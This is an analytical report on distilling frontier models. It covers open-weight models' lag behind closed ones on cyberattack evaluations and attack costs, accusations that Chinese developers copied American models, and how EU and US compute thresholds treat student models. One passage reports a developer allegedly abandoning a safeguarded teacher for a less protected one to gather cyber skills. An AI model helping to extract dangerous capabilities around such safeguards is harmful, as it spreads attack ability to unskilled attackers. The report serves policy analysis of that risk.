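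Both open models did relatively worse on the long network attack than on the short tasks. A short task isolates one skill, while the attack requires a model to choose a route, keep track of the machines it has reached, and recover when something fails. Students that learned to operate websites by copying were also weaker on long tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI says it can't tell from its records whether such stalls come from too little security skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

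The long attacks are probably the better guide to what an unskilled attacker could do with a model alone. The short tasks are a better guide to how much a model could help someone who can plan the attack themselves. A single figure for the lag hides the difference between 4 and 7 months, which is a large part of the time a defender has to prepare.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices:

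| Model | One network attack run (100 million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Low prices can partly make up for low reliability. A model that completes an attack one time in ten has about a 90% chance of completing it at least once in 22 attempts. An attacker could buy about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Claude run. But repetition helps only if the model sometimes gets past the hard steps and its failed attempts don't alert anyone. UK AISI's simulated networks don't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

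The institute thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later figure suggests that open models have stayed about as close to closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on an index from Epoch AI. That is at the longer end of UK AISI's range, but the two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown.

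Anthropic's own comparison suggests a shorter lag than Epoch AI's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits without human help. They say Mythos Preview became the first model to do this five months earlier. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and has an interest in how governments see open-weight Chinese models. The claim is compatible with Epoch AI's longer lag, because two models can both manage a kind of task even when one is much better at it.

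Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of trusted defenders, which should have made its exploit work hard for a rival to copy in bulk. Yet an open-weight model with the same kind of ability appeared within months. If a later developer could gain that ability only by copying a teacher's exploits in bulk, it should have taken longer. The ability could have come from reinforcement learning, general programming text, or a less restricted teacher, and the timing doesn't show which.

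The length of a lag is not enough to determine its cause. Suppose a developer reaches a given level of cyber skill four months after the leader, having trained partly on the leader's outputs. Copying saved it one month if it would have needed five months on its own, and eight months if it would have needed a year, but the measured lag is four months either way. A lag could also shorten because published methods improved, the follower got more chips, or leading companies took longer to release what they had built.

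Comparing lags across skills could show better than any single figure whether teacher models' refusals leave a serious gap in what students learn. If they do, developers who rely on copying should be further behind on cyberattacks than on ordinary programming. Current estimates are too coarse to tell. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models "several months" behind in general, which could include the 4 to 7 months estimated for cyber.

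### Biology

There is little public evidence on biology. UK AISI tested only cyber ability and warns against drawing any conclusions about other capabilities from its results. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) compared matched models pre-trained with and without text related to biological threats, but that tests what a model learns from pre-training text, not from a teacher. The closest controlled test of learning from a safeguarded teacher is the one in chemistry.

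The missing-data argument is probably stronger in biology than in cyber. Weapons work would depend more on particular facts, which a teacher's harmless answers may never mention. Results are also harder to check. A developer can test within seconds whether an exploit runs, and so can generate thousands of attempts and reward the successes. An experiment with living material may take days or weeks, and a written protocol can look right but still fail. The reinforcement learning that raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit score would therefore be much harder to reproduce for laboratory work. Some of the skill is also manual and difficult to convey in text.

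However, a teacher that refuses dangerous questions may withhold less than it seems to, because much of the relevant science is in published papers and textbooks that are already in base models' pre-training data. Teachers also answer ordinary biology questions freely, and a student might learn from harmless answers how to plan an experiment or work out why one failed, then apply those skills to what it learned in pre-training. DeepSeek's larger students did well on graduate-level science questions after training only on their teacher's text, which suggests that scientific reasoning passes to a student much as mathematical reasoning does.

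The chemistry result makes that possibility hard to dismiss, but it covers only one area of chemistry, so its figure of 40% of the gap can't be taken as an estimate for biology. The two fields differ in how much they depend on obscure facts and on lab practice, and these factors are the most likely to determine how much a student model can learn from harmless text.

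## How much copying has helped developers behind the leaders

Copying that passes dangerous skills to a student model matters less if the student's developer would soon have had those skills anyway. Anthropic and the US government say that Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to copying American models. They have published a good deal about the copying but almost no measurements of how much it contributed to that progress.

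### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese developers. It detected the campaign by MiniMax, the largest user of the three, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven developers and gives new counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

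| Developer | February count | September count | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) | reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | reasoning, agent skills, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
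| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | agentic coding, tool use |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | reasoning, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | coding conversations, grading |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

An exchange isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software, which is ordinary engineering, not distillation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of those answers for training. But Anthropic's figures leave out any copying it didn't detect, as well as copying from other companies' models.

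The accusation against Zhipu is the most relevant to the spread of dangerous skills. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that later produced working browser exploits, Zhipu allegedly tried to collect cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model. It gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to another US company's top model, which Zhipu's staff judged to be less well protected. If that is right, GLM-5.3 probably learned from security examples supplied by another model, so its exploit skill is poor evidence about what a model can learn from harmless text.

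Anthropic adds that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved performance on coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. These are the right experiments to run, but Anthropic gives no numbers for them.

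On 8 September, the US government made a stronger claim in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of the companies' effort but don't show how much they gained. The agencies also say that copying significantly shortens development, but don't estimate by how much.

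### China's replies

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li complain that the advisory contains no evidence. The advisory lists models and approximate dates, but the agencies published no records that an outsider could check.

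Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had also not answered the Global Times in June, when Anthropic first accused it. The newspaper's June report, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

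These replies mostly defend distillation as legitimate. They don't address how much it helped.

### Teachers that came out after their student

Some of the advisory's dates can't be right as written. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve American models came out after R1. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The last three also came out after the period in which the advisory says the copying took place.

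The agencies may be using "V3" and "R1" to cover later versions as well. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept the V3 name through DeepSeek-V3.2. In that case, the list could be accurate about the later versions, but it would not be evidence about the original R1, the model people usually mean when they argue that copying let China catch up.

The older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, don't write long reasoning traces, so they are unlikely sources for R1's main advance. A more likely source would be o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but it isn't on the list. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning around the time of R1's release.

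Anthropic's account of Alibaba has a similar but smaller problem. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the 151 million exchanges date from May to July 2026. Lù and Reddy had already published their web-agent experiments with a Qwen3.5 model in April. Any copying that shaped that model must have happened earlier, so the 151 million exchanges can't include it.

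### A cheap start

Nathan Lambert and Beren Millidge, who both train models professionally, think outsiders overrate copying. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that he acknowledges also trains on other models' outputs. In a June 2026 essay on his website, he argues that copied text mostly gets a model started on a skill, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, where the model has to practise on its own attempts.

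A developer without a teacher model can get that foothold by having its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tuning it on the few successes, and repeating. This takes much more computation when successes are rare. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one good example, while a teacher that solves it half the time needs about two. If the developer's model already solves the problem one time in five, it needs about five attempts, so the teacher saves only about three attempts per example.

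This is why copying should help a developer most in a field that is new to it. Lambert cites CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A follower could buy a first set of worked solutions to such problems and build on them. In coding or school mathematics, where the follower's own models are already good, another million answers from Claude help less.

Millidge points out that human experts could also provide the first examples. American companies pay data firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts' worked solutions, and China has plenty of experts. He suspects that Chinese developers copy from models because copying is much cheaper and easier than managing people. If so, losing access to American models would raise their costs and slow them for a while. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reaches a similar conclusion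 and predicts that independent developers would suffer more than the big technology companies, which have other data.

DeepSeek's experiments only partly support Millidge. Reinforcement learning alone taught its models to reason, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored far lower on the AIME mathematics test after reinforcement learning than after training on R1's outputs. A developer of small models may therefore lose a lot if it has no stronger model to copy, even if a developer of very large models can do without one.

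Lambert's view also depends on how much text the followers collected. In February, he estimated in Interconnects that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so Moonshot and MiniMax together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, since the fine-tuning set for Ai2's Olmo 3 had only 20 billion. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but the September figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times higher, so that part of his argument is out of date.

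At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Even at $10 per million tokens, they would cost $15 million to $38 million, about as much as a low-end pre-training run for a leading model. The actual cost could be far lower because much of an exchange is text sent to the model, which costs less than text the model generates. Nobody has published what Alibaba paid. Still, Alibaba presumably thinks it benefits from an effort this large.

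Lambert gives a good reason to accept the third premise, and it is stronger than anything in the advisory. Chinese developers often have more money than they can spend on chips, because export controls limit the supply. He calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", since every answer they buy is computed on someone else's chips.

### What copying is worth in computing power

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower can make up for such a gap only with something that helps it more than it helps the leader. Copying does this, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. Better research ideas don't, since the leaders have at least as many of them, and both sides can use published ideas.

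Epoch AI guesses that copying lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. These are savings in training data and parameters, so neither translates directly into a saving in compute.

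A simple model turns this guess into time. Suppose the leader's effective compute, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor of g each year. A follower has a tenth as much, and copying makes that go k times further. The follower then trails by

lag = log(10/k) / log(g) years

If g is 10, a follower that doesn't copy is 12 months behind. A threefold gain from copying cuts that lag to about 6 months, and a fivefold gain cuts it to about 3.6 months. Faster growth shortens all three lags, and at g = 100 they are half as long. These values of g are only illustrative, but they suggest that a several-fold gain shortens the lag by months, not years.

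In this model, copying shortens a follower's lag once. A follower that keeps copying equally well then stays a fixed time behind, and catches up further only if it gets more chips or better methods. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that open models have trailed by a roughly constant amount of time.

The history of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much copying contributed. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compares the two countries' best models on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Most of the catching up happened before 2026, when Anthropic published its counts of copying,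 though earlier copying could have gone uncounted. The think tank favours stronger protection for American models, but it accepts that the narrowing gap doesn't prove copying caused it and that some of China's gains come from its own engineering.

An article in Just Security, an online policy journal, argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". This claim is more modest and easier to defend, and Lambert and Millidge could agree with it.

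### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

The sharpest factual dispute is over whether Anthropic's Fable 5 helped Moonshot develop Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The September advisory repeats the accusation and says Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no impact on K3 as a teacher because it came out too late.

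Both could be right. "Significant" describes the amount of data, and Moonshot could have collected a lot of it without much effect on the model. A developer can add new text to the final rounds of fine-tuning, but not to pre-training that it has already finished. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), published on the day of K3's release, reported that Fable 5 had also been under US export controls for a time. The controls probably left Moonshot even less time to copy it.

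Anthropic's account doesn't support the government's claim, although Anthropic should know best who used Fable. It says only one case in its September report involved Fable, and the case it describes is Zhipu's failed attempt. In the ten days it examined most closely, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, the vast majority of them to Opus models. The government could still be right, because Anthropic published only selected cases and US agencies may have other sources. But the public evidence that K3 learned from Opus is much stronger than the evidence that it learned from Fable.

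Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally beats Claude Opus 4.8 and trails Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. If the outputs from other developers' models used to train K3 came mainly from Opus models, then K3 surpassed those models and must have gained part of its ability elsewhere, most likely from Moonshot's own reinforcement learning.

If K3 came close to Fable by copying it, a leader's advantage might last only weeks after release, and keeping the best model away from rivals would protect that advantage. Restricting Fable would have made little difference if K3 reached that level through Moonshot's own training and text generated by Opus.

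### ByteDance and other possible tests

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the closest thing to a comparison group. It has more money and staff than Moonshot, and Anthropic has not accused it. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* relays a Chinese report, based on anonymous insiders, that the company barred GPT-generated text from its training data in 2023 and tested its models for resemblance to GPT. Its researchers asked for an exception after DeepSeek-R1, again when American companies got much better chips, and again after Kimi K3. Founder Zhang Yiming reportedly told them, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill."

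Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) notes that smaller rivals have surpassed ByteDance's best models, and *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) adds that several of those rivals are on Anthropic's list. This fits the idea that copying helps a lot, as ByteDance's own researchers evidently thought it would.

But this is one company, and it differs from its rivals in other ways. It has put great effort into video generation, where it is among the world's best, and its language models rarely appear on international leaderboards. The rule is also uncertain. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance’s Seed team won’t rely on AI distillation* (2026) cautions that the original news report described a statement to one research team, not a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

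A developer could estimate much more accurately how much copying helped by training two versions of its model from the same base model, one with the teacher model's text and one without, and giving both the same reinforcement learning. The version without the teacher's text should get a realistic substitute, such as its own filtered attempts or human solutions, because any serious developer would replace the missing text. The most useful result would be how much more reinforcement learning that version needs to reach the same score. Moonshot has already made this kind of comparison for security material, so the method is practical. A company that denies copying has little reason to publish the result, but one that openly trains on the outputs of open-weight models could do so.

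Outsiders could also watch a developer that loses access to the model it copies. If copying is central, the developer should fall further behind over its next model or two, mainly in the skills it had been copying. If it falls another three months behind in agentic coding and another month behind in everything else, copying probably accounts for about two of those three months. So far there has been no clear loss of access to study. When Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted to another group. A developer cut off from Claude could also start copying a different model, in which case the test would measure only Claude's advantage over the next best model.

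### More developers at the same level

Anything that makes training more efficient can have an access effect, where more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability, and a performance effect, where developers with the largest budgets can go beyond the level they could reach before. A better chip or algorithm usually has both effects, but copying from a rival mostly has the access effect, because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

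Leaders still gain something from distillation by training new models on the outputs of their own unreleased ones. Lambert thinks this helped Claude Sonnet move ahead of Claude Opus for a time. Restrictions on copying by other developers wouldn't affect this practice, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's model.

For dangerous capabilities, the access effect matters more. A student model can be dangerous without beating its teacher if it is capable enough to do serious harm. Once it reaches that level, the number of people who have it depends mostly on whether its developer releases the weights. Someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need to distil a model if a capable one is free to download.

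The date when the first open-weight developer reaches a dangerous capability level therefore matters much more than when the others do. Suppose Developer A would reach that level 9 months after the leaders on its own but gets there in 5 by copying, while Developer B doesn't copy and needs 7. If both release their weights, A's copying makes the capability openly available 2 months earlier, although it saved A 4 months. Copying by any one developer matters less when there are many capable open-weight developers, unless nearly all of them rely on copying, as the US agencies believe.

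### Why copying alone doesn't take the lead

A student model trained only to imitate a teacher model would be only as good as the teacher, even if it imitated perfectly.

A developer can raise that ceiling a little by filtering out the teacher's mistakes. It can also combine several teachers, taking code from one and mathematics from another. The agencies say the Chinese companies try to do this. The resulting model could be better overall than each teacher without beating any teacher at that teacher's best subject. To clearly surpass them, a developer needs a source of improvement other than the teachers' text, usually reinforcement learning, and the chips to run it.

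Copying also takes time. MiniMax needed only a day to start collecting answers from a new Claude model, but it still had to train on them. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take, and the leaders keep improving their models during that time. They may also have used the copied model internally before selling access to it. If a leader keeps a model to itself for two months and a follower then takes three months to collect the text and train, the follower matches the model five months after the leader first had it, at best.

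Copying is limited as a way to win a race, but a follower that has used it to get close needs a smaller advance of its own to pass the leader. Epoch AI gives this as a reason catching up matters even for a company that wants to be first.

### When the student becomes a teacher

A model trained on another model's outputs can itself be used to train others if it is released with open weights. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Raschka, in *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, adds that Thinking Machines did its own pre-training, on 45 trillion tokens, and used text from the open models for the first round of fine-tuning.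 Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning on more than 30 million of Inkling's own attempts. Lambert and Millidge describe the same split between copied data and a developer's own training, and Thinking Machines has no reason to hide it.

American companies forbid rivals to train on GPT or Claude outputs. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that if a Chinese developer does so anyway and releases the resulting model's weights, an American company can lawfully train on that model. China's Ministry of Commerce therefore has a point when it says that American companies distil Chinese models, although using a freely released model is different from breaking another model's terms of use.

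Nobody has shown that any of Claude's or GPT's skill reached Inkling through Kimi K2.5. The US agencies accuse Moonshot of using GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, but they don't name any model whose outputs were used to train K2.5. Even if there was one, Inkling's own reinforcement learning could easily have contributed more to its skill than anything passed on through K2.5.

When models are trained in a chain, each on the outputs of the one before, each should be less capable than its teacher. If the students started from similar levels and each closed half the gap to its teacher, about as much as Lù and Reddy's web agent did on its training sites, the second student would close only a quarter of the gap to the original model. But a developer can make up the loss by adding its own reinforcement learning before releasing its student, which gives the next developer a better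 teacher.

The second copy is also easier to make than the first, because an open-weight teacher's reasoning is visible and the developer can generate as much text from it as its own hardware allows. After K3 came out, ByteDance's researchers proposed using only open-weight teachers, which would have avoided the accounts and regional restrictions that got other companies into trouble, but Zhang reportedly refused that as well. Other developers can choose differently without anyone's permission, and neither Moonshot nor the American companies can take back a copy that someone has already downloaded.

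## What compute thresholds miss and what they still catch

Several AI safety laws apply their strictest duties only above a set amount of training compute, so a developer that saves compute by training on another model's outputs may never reach the threshold at which it must test for dangerous capabilities.

Lawmakers chose training compute because it tracks ability fairly well and is known early. As developers use more compute to train a language model, its errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, a pattern called a scaling law. Developers also have to reserve chips before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute they will use months before they have a finished model to test. Epoch AI, in a joint article with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, adds that outsiders can audit the figure afterwards and compare it across companies.

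The link between compute and ability was strongest when nearly all the compute went into pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training's share was 90% to 99% when the EU drafted its AI Act. Reasoning training has since weakened the link. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after extra training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Distillation also weakens the link, because part of the compute behind the student's skill is counted in the teacher's total.

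### The compute behind one student

A common rule estimates training compute from a model's size and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. A model that is only writing text skips the adjustment, so its compute is about 2 × P × D. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, P counts only the parameters in use.

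The table applies this rule to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, whose base model Alibaba pre-trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's sister model, took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The table is based on the assumption that the same is true of R1.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
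| Writing the text, by the teacher | 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Pre-training the student's base model | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, plus a fifth | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |

The copying (the first two rows) takes about 0.03% as much compute as the student's pre-training. The full total is three quarters of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws. It would stay below these thresholds even with several passes through the text or twice as much reinforcement learning for the teacher. No method of counting would put this student above a threshold, because its teacher and its base model both took relatively little compute to train.

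Suppose the same student learned from a much larger teacher, with 500 billion parameters in use and 100 trillion tokens of pre-training. By the same rule, training that teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Writing the 4 billion tokens takes only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the student's total without the teacher's training stays at 3.5 × 10²⁴. Including that training makes the total nearly 90 times higher and puts it above every threshold, so the result for this student depends entirely on whether the teacher's training counts.

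The compute used to generate the text matters only in very large campaigns. Alibaba may have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens from Claude. Processing that many with a teacher of this size would have taken up to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a third of the EU threshold. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of that model's pre-training compute, which it calls an extreme case.

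### What the EU counts

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The Act uses training compute as evidence of those capabilities. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if "the cumulative amount of computation ..." exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the provider releases the weights for free.

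Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up the compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer that trains on synthetic text that isn't publicly accessible must count the compute used to generate it, "including discarded data", so if it generated 100 answers and kept 10, it must count the compute for all 100. A developer that starts from existing weights must also count the compute that produced them, so a student's total includes its base model. But developers may leave out "compute used to train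 parent model(s) used in distillation". Both students in the example therefore have an EU total of about 3.5 × 10²⁴, even though one's teacher was trained with about 75 times as much compute as the other's.

The guidelines also exempt the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text, because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer that downloads OpenThoughts 3 counts only the compute it uses to train on it, while one that privately buys the same number of similar answers must also count the compute the teacher model used to generate them. A customer of a closed model can't calculate that figure properly without knowing the teacher's parameter count. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error on the overall estimate, which is usually plenty because generating the text takes only a small part of the total compute.

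The rule on modifying someone else's model leaves a more serious gap. In the European Commission's view, a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" in the guidelines is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this high figure as a benefit because it spares "most fine-tuning, adaptations, and minor modifications".

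Training on a teacher model's outputs can change a model significantly with far less compute than training the base model took. The OpenThoughts 3 dataset, for example, made a 7-billion-parameter model far better at competition mathematics. One pass through the dataset's 10 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.06% of the compute used to train the base model. Ten passes would take less than 1%.

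The same gap exists for large models. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so pre-training it would have taken about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used 45 trillion tokens, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. Another company could fine-tune K3 on up to 15 trillion tokens of a stronger model's text before reaching a third of that compute. DeepSeek's students were trained on less than a three-thousandth as many tokens. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find a smaller modification significant, but the company would have little reason to report itself.

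### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10²⁶ threshold to American policy. It required developers to report to the government on models above that level, but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted and did not address distillation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the threshold.

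California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Neither category clearly covers the computing power a different model uses to write the training text, and neither covers the computing power used to train that other model.

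It is also doubtful whether SB 53 would apply to a company that builds a student on someone else's base model. The compute used to train the base model counts towards the student's total, but the law's duties fall on a frontier developer, defined as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A company that uses 10²² FLOP to fine-tune a model that someone else trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has arguably not used enough itself.

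Under some company safety policies, one freely downloadable student model can make the next seem less dangerous. SB 53 avoids this problem because it excludes a risk as already public only if the information is accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so the first student's answers don't count as a public source.

New York came closer to regulating distillation directly. As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act's definition of distillation included training on "the output of a larger artificial intelligence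 model", so black-box distillation was covered.

The amendments to the Act removed both the distillation clause and the dollar-cost test, as Cooley's law-firm commentary *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The new definition in New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

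The deleted clause would have done less than its wording suggests, because the Act's duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A small company that had trained only one student model, for $10 million, would have had no duties. The clause also covered only students that were smaller than their teachers and trained by "supervised learning", so it left out reinforcement learning in which a teacher grades the student's attempts.

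Many students would also have fallen below the $5 million floor. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed and $2 per chip-hour, fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would cost less than $1,000. Including the base model's pre-training would bring the total to about $3.9 million. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own larger ones.

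### Proposals to count the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose two remedies. The first would give a student model the same duties as a model above the threshold whenever its teacher was above it, however little compute the student used. The second would lower the threshold for student models tenfold, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States, because they estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten.

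The table applies these ideas to the two students from the worked example.

| Rule | Covers the student of DeepSeek-R1? | Covers the student of the larger teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold as it stands | no | no |
| California's and New York's threshold as it stands | no | no |
| EU threshold, with the teacher's training added | no | yes |
| Teacher rule, EU or US threshold | no | yes |
| Tenfold cut in the EU | yes | yes |
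| Tenfold cut in the US | no | no |

The teacher rule disregards how much the student learned. A half-billion-parameter model that fails most competition problems would be subject to the same duties as one nearly as capable as its teacher. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total has a similar fault. The total would be a poor guide to ability, since each student acquires only part of the teacher's skill. This method also counts the same training more than once. If ten students learn from a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, their totals add up to more than 3 × 10²⁷, although the teacher's developer trained it only once. Double counting does little harm if the total is used only to flag models for a closer look.

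Both methods also require someone to know which model was the teacher. A developer that trains on a public dataset, or on transcripts from a reseller, may not know which model wrote the text. If the teacher was itself trained on another model's outputs, regulators would have to decide how far back to look. Thinking Machines, for example, may not know whose outputs helped to train Kimi K2.5. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms has a strong reason not to name the rival, so the duties would fall mostly on companies that disclose their teachers.

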